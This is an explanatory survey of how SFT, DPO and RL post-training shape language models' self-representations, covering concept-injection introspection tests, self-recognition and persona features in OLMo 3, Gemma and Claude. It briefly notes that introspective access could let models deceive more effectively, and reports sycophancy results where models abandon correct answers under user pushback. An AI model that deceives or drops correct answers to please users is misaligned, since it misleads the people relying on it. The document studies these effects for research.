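# How the choice of post-training objective shapes a language model's representations of itself

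## The three training objectives and the kinds of self-representation at issue

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Developers first pretrain the network on trillions of tokens of existing text. The resulting base model continues documents and has no settled role in a conversation. Post-training is the later training that turns the base model into an assistant, and it uses three main objectives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given example answers. Contrastive preference training raises the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse, usually through direct preference optimization (DPO). Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce its own answers and weights each one by a reward.

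Post-trained models seem to carry some information about themselves: their current internal state, which text they wrote, whether an answer is likely to be wrong, and what character they present. It is an open question whether the choice of objective affects this information. Developers mostly choose objectives for benchmark scores and cost. If the objective also determines what a model represents about itself, they are choosing that too, whether or not they intend to. If the training data or the base model matters more, changing the objective will have little effect on these self-representations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, writes that a model with real access to its own states could explain its reasoning more reliably and, more speculatively, could deceive more effectively.

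### The three losses

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer of $|y|$ tokens, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one. A model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives the answer a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the product of its token probabilities. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

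where $D$ is a set of prompts with example answers and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. People or other models usually write these answers before training begins. The loss has no term for a bad answer, and none for what the model would have written if left alone.

DPO needs two answers to each prompt, a chosen one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. It minimises the average over such pairs of

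$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly departures from that copy count. The bracketed term measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It starts at zero because the model and its copy are initially identical, and the loss falls as the term grows. The term can grow even while both answers become less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls faster, so DPO need not train the model to imitate either answer.

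The value of $\beta$ means little without the exact form of the loss. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), divide each answer's log ratio by the answer's length and set $\beta$ to 5. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, use the plain form with $\beta = 0.1$. For a 300-token answer, Ai2's setting corresponds to a plain $\beta$ of about 0.017, which is weaker than Macar and colleagues' setting.

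For RL, a common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model samples a group of $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to one prompt, and a checker gives each a reward $R(x, y_i)$. In the version that Ettinger and colleagues use, each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average,

$$A_i = R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R(x,y_j),$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\Big).$$

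Here $r_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ of answer $i$ under the current parameters, divided by its probability under the parameters that sampled it. The clip function limits this ratio to a fixed range, 0.8 to 1.272 in Ai2's runs, which keeps any single update small. Suppose the model samples eight answers to a maths problem, and each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. If two are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, so Ai2 discards such groups.

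The original GRPO also divides the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, averages the loss separately for each answer, and penalises drift from a reference model. Ai2 dropped all three and multiplies each term by a correction, omitted above, for small numerical mismatches between the sampling and training software. When a program can check the answers, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The label fits OLMo 3 only in part, because programs check its mathematics, code and instruction-following, while another language model, Qwen3 32B, grades its general chat.

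### Contrast and authorship

These objectives can differ in two separate ways that are easy to confuse. First, an objective is contrastive if it makes some answers less likely as it makes others more likely. Second, its training text is on-policy if the model being trained produced it, and off-policy if it came from anyone or anything else. DPO uses the same formula whether the two answers are on-policy or off-policy. SFT can also train a model on its own answers, if a developer samples many and keeps the good ones.

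| | Off-policy text | On-policy text |
|---|---|---|
| Raises example answers only | SFT on answers by people or other models | SFT on the model's own filtered answers |
| Sets better answers against worse | DPO on pairs by other models | DPO on pairs the model sampled; GRPO |

GRPO belongs in the lower row because subtracting the group average gives below-average answers a negative weight. Ordinary SFT and GRPO therefore differ in both contrast and authorship, so comparing them cannot show which one produced an effect. Real recipes also fall between the columns. The preference data for Tülu 3, an earlier post-training recipe, came from a pool of both on-policy and off-policy models (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*). Even OLMo 3's RL is, strictly speaking, slightly off-policy, since sampling runs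 alongside training and some answers come from parameters a few updates old. This hardly matters for questions about self-recognition, because the text is still the model's own.

### The OLMo 3 sequence and who wrote its preference pairs

Much of the evidence on training stages comes from OLMo 3, because Ai2 released the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and datasets from every stage (Ai2, *Olmo 3* announcement, 2025). Researchers can run the same test on each checkpoint to see at which stage a capacity first appears.

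The family has models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues describe three stages of base training: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected data, and an extension to longer texts. Ai2 then trains the base model into a Think model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The Instruct model, which answers directly, goes through the same three stages but starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so an Instruct "SFT" checkpoint has been through two rounds of SFT.

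The base model was also trained on material about self-assessment. For midtraining, Ai2 had GPT-4.1 and o4-mini generate exercises in recovering from mistakes and estimating a problem's difficulty, under headings that include "self-awareness" and "self-evaluation". Any ability of an OLMo 3 model to track errors may therefore come partly from these exercises, whichever post-training objective is used.

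Each stage starts from the model produced by the previous one and changes more than the objective, so comparing checkpoints doesn't isolate the objective's effect. In the 7B Instruct model, SFT used about 2.15 million prompts and a learning rate (the size of each parameter update) of $8 \times 10^{-5}$. DPO used about 260,000 pairs and a learning rate eighty times smaller. RL used about 172,000 prompts at that same smaller rate. The sources of the answers also changed. If a capacity appears at the DPO checkpoint, the cause might be the contrast in the loss, the new data, or the combination of either with the earlier SFT. If the capacity is still present after RL, the checkpoints alone can't show whether RL would have produced it without the earlier stages. Ai2's RL-Zero models offer one way to address this problem because they go straight from the 7B base model to RL.

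A cleaner comparison starts from a single checkpoint and varies the loss. Macar and colleagues did this with 5,000 preference pairs on the 32B model. Blank and colleagues did it on the 7B model, measuring how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The rate was 12.5% at the SFT checkpoint. More SFT, on the chosen answers from Ai2's preference data, raised it to 21.3%. The rate was 31.6% for the official DPO checkpoint and at least that high for six other contrastive losses. Even this comparison does not quite isolate the loss, because SFT on the chosen answers never uses the rejected ones.

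Who wrote those answers matters for any claim that models learn about themselves from their own output. The Instruct preference data has three parts, whose sizes Blank and colleagues give as 125,000, 125,000 and 10,000 pairs:

- In the "delta learning" pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one. The method relies on the gap in quality between the two.
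- For the judged pairs, Ai2 drew four answers per prompt from a pool of 22 models, always including two from weaker models. GPT-4.1 graded them; the best became the chosen answer and the worst the rejected one. The pool included GPT-4.1 itself, Gemma 3, Mistral, Yi, many Qwen models and three sizes of OLMo 2.
- In the multi-turn conversations, the two answers differ only in the last turn, which came either from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 or from the same two Qwen models.

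This list includes no OLMo 3 checkpoint. The closest model on it is OLMo 2, the previous generation. OLMo 3's DPO stage is therefore contrastive and off-policy, so anything that first appears at that stage arose without training on the model's own text. OLMo 3 starts to learn from its own sampled answers during RL.

### Looking inside a model

Self-representation here means internal structure that carries information about the model's own states, outputs, errors or character. Finding it requires access to the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Most current language models are a stack of layers, and each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. In Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, this vector has 5,376 components.

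A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of activations, $w \cdot h$. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers add a steering vector, which stands for a concept or trait, to the residual stream and observe whether behaviour shifts towards that concept or trait. Sparse features come from an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Many of these items correspond to recognisable concepts. A crosscoder is a dictionary of this sort trained on two models at once.

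With these tools researchers study four kinds of self-representation.

Self-monitoring is internal computation that tracks the model's current state and can affect its output. In one demonstration, Lindsey injected a steering vector for text in capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1. The model reported noticing an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this.

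Self-recognition is the ability to distinguish the model's own output from text by anyone else. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as the model's previous reply, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a "bread" vector to the activations just before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier internal state.

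An error representation is internal activity that predicts whether the model's own answer is or will be wrong. Earlier evidence that models can make such predictions came from their behaviour. According to Macar and colleagues, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models judge the correctness of their answers with well-calibrated confidence, and that training can teach models to predict which questions they can answer. If a probe could read the same information from the residual stream before the answer was complete, the activity it read would be an error representation.

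A persona feature is a direction or sparse feature that represents a character or trait and shifts behaviour when researchers change it. Blank and colleagues derived a candidate for sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B. They averaged the residual stream over the DPO model's responses to their test questions and subtracted the same average for the SFT model. They found that the resulting vector had the strongest causal effect at layer 20. Such a vector may also capture other differences between the two checkpoints, such as tone or length, so it is only a hypothesis that the vector represents sycophancy.

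None of the four implies consciousness. A phone that dims its screen when its battery is low tracks its own state and adjusts its behaviour, but nobody concludes that it is conscious. Lindsey explicitly leaves aside whether AI systems have subjective experience.

### Concept injection

The most common test of self-monitoring is concept injection, in the form that Lindsey developed. The researcher first makes a steering vector for a word such as "bread". The model reads the prompt "Tell me about bread", and the researcher records the residual stream at a layer $L$, at the last position before the answer starts. Subtracting the average over many other words removes what all such prompts have in common:

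$$v_c = h_c^{(L)} - \bar h_{\text{baseline}}^{(L)}.$$

Macar and colleagues average over 100 baseline words. During the test, the researcher replaces $h^{(L)}$ with $h^{(L)} + \alpha v_c$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The choice of $L$ and $\alpha$ matters. A weak injection has no visible effect, and a very strong one makes the output incoherent. For Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues used layer 37 and a strength of 4, which gave the best results.

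In the prompt, the writer introduces themselves as an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. The writer then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. Another language model grades the replies. The detection rate is the share of injection trials on which the model reports an injected thought, and the false positive rate is the share of control trials, with no injection, on which it does the same. Naming the concept is scored separately because adding a "bread" vector in a late layer makes the word "bread" more likely even if the model detects nothing, so a correct name alone is weak evidence of detection. To answer the yes-or-no question correctly, the model needs some signal that its state is unusual for the context.

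Detection should be measured as the difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate, because a model that always answers yes detects every injection. For the base version of Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues measured detection rates of about 40 to 42% at injection strengths up to 4, and a false positive rate of 42.3%. The difference is about zero, so the model answers yes about equally often whether or not anything was injected.

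A positive difference might arise only because the vector makes the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors into Claude Opus 4.1 during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found that it did not answer yes more often. Published scores also differ in what they count. Lindsey's figure of about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 counts only trials in which the model both detected the injected concept and named it correctly, so it is not comparable with a plain detection rate.

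A difference of zero is also ambiguous. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whose answers denied any injection by default. They used the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into token probabilities, and found clear signs of detection in the residual stream that faded in the last layers. A training stage that raises the detection rate may therefore have built a new representation or only changed the model's answers about one it already had.

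### Four views

Researchers disagree about which part of training leads a model to represent itself. One view is that contrastive preference training creates self-monitoring and imitation does not. The main evidence for this view comes from Macar and colleagues. Another view is that a model learns to recognise its output as its own by training on the consequences of that output. A third is that post-training selects a persona from the many that pretraining made available, and that the content of the data matters more than the objective. Sceptics reply that the tests do not show self-representation, because a model could pass them by detecting a disturbance or an unusual text without representing either as its own.

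## The view that contrastive preference training creates self-monitoring

On this view, a model learns to monitor its own state because training pushes it towards better answers and away from worse ones, and imitating good answers does not have the same effect. The first evidence came from concept injection in Claude models. Evidence about specific objectives comes only from the OLMo 3 family, where researchers could change the loss.

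### Differences among Claude models

Lindsey tested nine production models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, using vectors for 50 words at several layers and four injection strengths. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the injected concept on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey picked the best layer and strength after trying them all, and most settings scored lower. In 100 control trials, the production models never claimed to detect a thought.

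Among the other production models, performance did not track general capability closely, and two comparisons suggest that post-training matters. First, base models often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there, and none scored above zero after Lindsey subtracted the false positives. Second, Lindsey tested "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic trains from the same base models as its products but with different post-training, designed to minimise refusals. Some of these variants had high false positive rates. Others did better than the corresponding production model, because some older production models were reluctant to take part in the exercise. Since a variant and its production counterpart share a base model, the difference between them must come from post-training.

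Lindsey does not describe the objectives in either pipeline, so the Claude results can't show which part of post-training is responsible. They also don't show how much of the gap between successive Claude generations comes from pretraining.

### The stage at which detection appears

Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, compared the base version of Gemma 3 27B with the instruct version, which Google post-trained for conversation. The base model answered yes on roughly 40% of trials whether or not there was an injection. The instruct model answered yes on 38% of injection trials and on none of the control trials. Post-training therefore left the detection rate almost unchanged and removed the false positives.

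The 38% detection rate is an average over 500 concepts, and the rate varied widely among them. The instruct model detected 55 concepts, including garlic and trees, at least 90% of the time, and never detected 63 others, including silk and mirrors. It gave no false positives in trials numbered 1 to 10, but the words "Trial 30" reliably led it to report a thought about apples.

The lack of a chat template probably does not explain the base model's failure. Base models have never learned the fixed markers around each turn that instruct models are trained with, so Macar and colleagues gave the base model plain text with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels. When they gave the instruct model the same conversation without its template, it detected fewer injections but still had no false positives.

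The Gemma checkpoints cover only the start and end of post-training. To study the stages between, Macar and colleagues tested the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, a later release in the OLMo 3 family, on Lindsey's 50 concepts. The base and SFT checkpoints both had high false positive rates. At layer 25 and strength 4, the SFT checkpoint's detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below its false positive rate. The DPO checkpoint was the first to combine a false positive rate near zero with some real detection. Its detection rate was 9.8 points above its false positive rate, so it detected about one injection in ten. It both detected and named the concept on 3.5% of trials, compared with about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

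### Changing the loss and keeping the data

Because the DPO stage also changed the data, Macar and colleagues further trained the SFT checkpoint under different losses, each time with the same 5,000 preference pairs. They drew the pairs from Ai2's Instruct preference data, which contains no text by OLMo 3.

They trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that freezes each weight matrix $W$ of the original model and learns a small correction to it,

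$$W' = W + s\,BA.$$

Here $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows, so the correction has far fewer trainable parameters than $W$. The scale $s$ is fixed. Each run went through the pairs once in batches of eight, for 625 updates. The table gives the results at layer 25 and strength 4, with the two official checkpoints for comparison.

| Training | Detection minus false positives (points) | Detected and named (%) |
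|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 ± 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Margin loss with KL penalty | +14.3 ± 1.6 | 6.8 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 ± 2.1 | 5.8 |
| *Official DPO checkpoint* | +9.8 ± 0.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 ± 1.4 | 2.4 |
| DPO with shuffled pairs | +0.6 ± 2.8 | 3.6 |
| *Official SFT checkpoint* | −11.5 ± 2.4 | 1.7 |
| SFT on chosen answers | −13.5 ± 3.6 | 4.6 |
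| SFT on chosen answers with KL penalty | −15.6 ± 3.6 | 4.8 |
| SFT on rejected answers | −16.2 ± 3.6 | 4.6 |
| DPO with reversed pairs | −21.8 ± 3.2 | 1.0 |

A negative score means that the model claimed to detect a thought more often on control trials than on injection trials. This can happen even if the model detects nothing, because injections make some replies incoherent and Macar and colleagues' grading rules count an incoherent reply as no detection. Suppose a model answers yes on 40% of control trials, and an injection garbles 30% of its replies but has no other effect. The model then answers yes on 40% of the remaining 70%, which is 28% of all injection trials, so its score is 28 − 40 = −12. This effect lowers the score more for models that answer yes more often by default, and not at all for models that never do.

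The same rule can hide real detection. If the model in this example said yes on half of its coherent injection trials, its detection rate would be 35% and its score −5, even though its coherent replies did distinguish the two kinds of trial. The SFT checkpoint's negative score shows that its yes answers are worthless as reports, but the checkpoint may still be sensitive to injections. The rise from −11.5 to +14.4 should not be read as a 26-point gain in detection, because a model can raise a negative score to zero just by saying yes less often. Only the part above zero requires the model to say yes more often when there is an injection than when there isn't.

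The last column of the table also suggests that DPO mainly reduces false positives. SFT on the chosen answers gives a higher rate of detecting and naming (4.6%) than the official DPO checkpoint (3.5%). A model that readily answers yes will sometimes name the right word, since the injected vector makes that word more likely. The SFT models, however, do not reliably answer no on the control trials.

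### What the comparisons rule out

Macar and colleagues first asked which parts of the DPO loss are needed. Without the reference model, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

which rewards any gap between the chosen and rejected answers, wherever the model started. The score fell only slightly, to +12.8, so the effect does not depend on measuring change against a frozen copy. The margin loss abandons the DPO formula altogether. With $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ for the average log probability per token of the two answers, it is

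$$\max\big(0,\;1-(\bar\ell_w-\bar\ell_l)\big)+0.5\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term has no further effect once the chosen answer leads by 1. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy. This loss did as well as DPO, so the effect does not depend on DPO's particular way of contrasting answers.

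The SFT runs test two other explanations for DPO's effect. SFT on the chosen answers scored −13.5, which suggests that learning to write those answers is not enough to improve self-monitoring. Adding a KL penalty to SFT, to keep the model close to its starting point as DPO does, gave a score of −15.6, so that constraint does not appear to explain the effect either. Macar and colleagues also applied DPO directly to the base model, where it scored +8.4, so DPO does not appear to need SFT first.

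The shuffled and reversed runs show that a contrastive loss is not enough by itself. In the shuffled run, each pair had a 50% chance of having its chosen and rejected answers swapped. Write $\Delta$ for the bracketed term in the DPO loss, the chosen answer's gain over the rejected one. Averaged over the two possible orders, the loss on a pair is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

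This is lowest at $\Delta=0$, where training starts, so on average the pairs do not push the model in either direction. The model trains on both answers with the same loss function as in standard DPO, yet it does not discriminate (+0.6). In the reversed run, the contrast always favours the worse answer, and the score is the lowest of all. The model has to learn to favour the *better* answer, so "contrastive preference training" is a more accurate name for the proposed cause than "contrast".

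If shuffled pairs give the model no direction to move in, though, it should have stayed near the SFT checkpoint's −11.5, but it finished 12 points higher. Perhaps the random updates happened to make it say yes less often. Whatever the reason, about half of the gap between the SFT checkpoint and standard DPO seems not to need any information about which answer is better, while the half above zero does.

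Macar and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$ for DPO but report results for only one learning rate for SFT, so DPO had more chances to work. More importantly for the question of objectives, none of their training runs used RL, and the only OLMo checkpoint with RL that they tested had already gone through DPO. GRPO also compares better answers with worse ones, so if contrast is what matters, RL applied directly to an SFT or base model should produce detection too, but they didn't test this.

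### Changing the data

If one kind of training example taught the model to report its states, removing those examples should remove the effect. Ai2's preference data covers eight domains: safety, language-processing tasks, instruction following, general chat, code, mathematics, science and multilingual text. Macar and colleagues repeated the DPO run leaving out one domain at a time, and then with each domain alone.

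| Domain | Score without it | Score with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | +11.5 | +3.8 |
| Language-processing tasks | +11.1 | +6.5 |
| Instruction following | +11.6 | +10.5 |
| General chat | +13.1 | +11.9 |
| Code | +14.2 | +8.3 |
| Mathematics | +12.7 | +7.8 |
| Science | +11.9 | +8.7 |
| Multilingual | +8.3 | +14.9 |

No domain is necessary, but it is less clear whether each is sufficient. Every domain is sufficient according to the paper's main text, but none is according to a caption in its appendix. Safety is the doubtful case, with a score of +3.8 and an uncertainty of ±2.7. It is surprising that safety has the weakest result, because one would expect a model to learn from safety data to deny having thoughts, and so to make fewer false claims about injections. Yet DPO on mathematics alone and DPO on code alone both did better. This pattern suggests that the objective matters more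 than the content of the data, at least for data of this general kind.

The content of the preference pairs did matter in a separate experiment on finished models. Removing a "refusal" direction from Gemma's activations had sharply raised detection, so Macar and colleagues suspected that learned denial was reducing it. They had GPT-4.1 mini generate about 1,000 pairs in which the chosen answer affirmed some functional counterpart to human feelings and the rejected answer denied it, then used the pairs to train five instruct models with DPO (OLMo 3.1 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 14B, Ministral 8B and Yi 1.5 9B). At injection strength 2, discrimination rose in all five, most in Gemma and Qwen and least in OLMo. Pairs that rewarded an emotional tone also raised false positives, and pairs that rewarded tentative wording had no effect.

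When the models were trained with SFT on the same data, they did not improve and often began to report injected thoughts whether or not there were any. This comparison is useful for the contrastive view because it extends the difference between DPO and SFT beyond OLMo. But all five models had already finished post-training, so the experiment does not show where their ability to detect injections first came from.

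### How strong the effect is, and where it fails

The result on OLMo depends on $\beta$. Scores were +5.8 at $\beta=0.01$, +14.4 at 0.1 and −0.3 at 0.5, so the headline figure is the best of three. In the DPO loss, each pair's gradient is scaled by $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns the preference. It falls to about 0.12 when $\beta\Delta=2$, which means $\Delta=4$ for $\beta=0.5$, $\Delta=20$ for $\beta=0.1$ and $\Delta=200$ for $\beta=0.01$. With a large $\beta$, the updates therefore shrink while the model is still close to where it began, and at 0.5 it may have changed too little. This can't explain why 0.01 did worse than 0.1, since the smaller value restrains the model less.

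Gemma is the harder case for the view. Macar and colleagues applied DPO to the Gemma 3 27B base model, which scored −2.7 at the start. Their best result was +4.6, at $\beta=0.005$, while the value that worked best on OLMo, 0.1, gave −4.9. Google's official instruct model scored +38.2 on the same test. Detection is strongest in Gemma, but a short DPO run reached only about an eighth of the official model's score. Macar and colleagues attribute the gap to stages or data in Google's recipe that they could not reproduce. They may be right, and they used only 5,000 pairs, a small fraction of what a developer would use. But the source of most of Gemma's detection ability is still unknown, and it may be some other part of post-training.

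It is also unclear why preference training on ordinary chat, code and mathematics should affect reports about injected thoughts, which never occur in training. Macar and colleagues traced detection in the instruct Gemma to internal features that promote a "no" answer by default and that injections suppress. They write that they "did not identify the mechanisms" by which post-training produces this.

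### Tests on other models

Several groups have looked for detection in other post-trained models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. Neither model had a false positive in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Detection peaked with the injection at layer 30 in both models, at 53.9% for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama. These rates exclude incoherent replies, so they are higher than Macar and colleagues' method would give. The models named the right concept much less often, on at most 13.9% of trials for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

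A LessWrong post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports the opposite for the same model. In 400 injection trials, the model never met Lindsey's full criteria, which require a coherent reply that immediately reports the thought and names it. The post tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular post-training. A simpler explanation is that the post tested only layers 70 to 100 of 126, where Lederman and Mahowald also found little. They measured 4.3% detection at layer 70 and 0.7% correct naming at layer 80. The post also used only two concepts and a compressed version of the weights.

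Results for smaller models are mixed. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters whether anything had changed in their computation. The pooled score, which is the chance that an intervention trial ranks above a control trial, was 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. In two of the models, a linear probe could detect the intervention from the activations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so the activations contained information that the models' answers did not reflect. At least one of the eight, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, had been post-trained, and this was evidently not enough for it to report these interventions accurately.

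Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, had more success with an easier question. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions, or nowhere, and let the model choose a position or "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, the instruct versions of Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B chose the right position on 54%, 44% and 66% of injection trials, where guessing among the positions would give 10%. With no injection, they answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time. Zou and colleagues had first selected the 300 concepts that each model located best, so these rates do not describe a typical concept.

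Together these studies make it likely that some post-trained models outside the Claude, Gemma and OLMo families can detect injections. Some of the apparent detection may be a general shift towards answering yes. In *Introspection or entropy?*, a test of 14 open models, injections shifted answers towards yes as much, on average, on unrelated factual questions as on the detection question. None of these studies compares training stages within a model family, so the evidence for the specific claim about DPO still comes from OLMo 3.1, with weak support from Gemma's base model.

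### Other tests on the same OLMo checkpoints

The closest thing to an independent check of the stage comparison uses a different disturbance. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, showed OLMo 3.1 32B two sentences. They disturbed its activations on one of them, either by setting random entries to zero (dropout) or by adding random noise, and asked the model which one. The base model already did better than chance, and every later checkpoint, including the SFT one, was more than 95% accurate. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found something similar with nine sentences and injected vectors. The OLMo 3 32B base model picked out the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when they injected at layer 0 and 37.7% of the time at layer 6, where guessing would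 give 11.1%.

Choosing which sentence changed is a different task from saying whether there was an injection at all, and Rubin and colleagues note that their result does not directly test the DPO finding. The difference may still be informative, because the question of which sentence changed has no default answer, so a habit of saying yes or no can't affect it. The base and SFT checkpoints do well on that question and badly on the yes-or-no one.

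Fornasiere and colleagues also asked the yes-or-no question about their own disturbances at each stage. They found that DPO made OLMo more reluctant to say yes when it was uncertain, without lowering its sensitivity. If the same holds for injected concepts, DPO may have mainly taught the model when to say no. Prompting alone can have a large effect of this kind. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave their Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 points.

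## The view that training a model to act teaches it to recognise its own output

Before choosing each new token, a language model reads the text it has just written. This happens in ordinary use, unlike the disturbance tested by concept injection. Some researchers argue that post-training encourages a model to distinguish this text from text written by others, because a post-trained model acts and then has to work with the results. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that post-trained models respond differently to their own text. In OLMo 3, this difference appears before the model has trained on any of its own text.

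### From prediction to action

During pretraining, a model reads each next token from an existing document, whatever it predicted. Its predictions never affect its later input, so it gains nothing from recognising its own words. janus (2023) calls this kind of training "consequence-blind" in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, and notes that the description becomes less accurate as text by language models enters the training data.

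Once the model generates text, it can go wrong by treating its own words as evidence. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that learns to imitate an expert stock trader from a record of the trades, without the private information behind them. Suppose the trader buys 90% of the time when a share is about to rise and 10% of the time when it is about to fall, and that rises and falls are equally likely. Anyone who sees the trader buy should then conclude that

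$$P(\text{rise}\mid\text{buy})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5}=0.9.$$

The model learns this correctly from the record. But when the model itself samples "buy", it has no private information, and the chance of a rise is still 50%. If it treats its own purchase as the trader's, it becomes confident of a rise without any evidence. A language model makes the same mistake when it writes a guess and then continues as if the guess were an established fact.

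Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call these errors auto-suggestive delusions. They propose that the model treat its own actions as interventions, which give no evidence about hidden facts, so that $P(\text{rise}\mid\text{do(buy)})=P(\text{rise})=0.5$. To do this, a model must keep track of which tokens are its own. They also show that supervised learning can teach a model to treat its actions either as interventions or as evidence, depending on the error signal, so the theory does not require RL.

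Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, predicted in 2023 that language models would form models of themselves through feedback of this kind. Kulveit pointed out that a model's output already changes the body of text from which its later inputs come. Fine-tuning, internet access and training on newer data would expose the model to the effects of its own output, and the tighter this loop became, the more the model would learn about itself. The loop Kulveit described runs largely through the outside world and successive training runs.

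In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) consider how a model's output becomes its input within a single conversation. Developers usually apply the post-training loss only to the Assistant's turns, which they choose for quality as well as likelihood. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that this could take a model from simulating the Assistant, as one character among many, to "enacting" it. Such a model should recognise when the preceding text is its own. It should also be more certain of its next token when continuing its own text, because greater certainty reduces the randomness that sampling adds to its behaviour.

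### Lower entropy on the model's own text

G. and Lindsey measure certainty by the entropy of the model's next-token distribution,

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero if the model is certain, and $e^H$ is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty.

Researchers already knew that post-training lowers entropy, an effect often called entropy collapse. Yang, Li and Holtzman reported in *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) that post-training cut the effective number of next tokens by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. G. and Lindsey argue that the collapse depends heavily on context. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers (equivalent to about 1.02 equally likely tokens)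 and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text (about 5.7 tokens).

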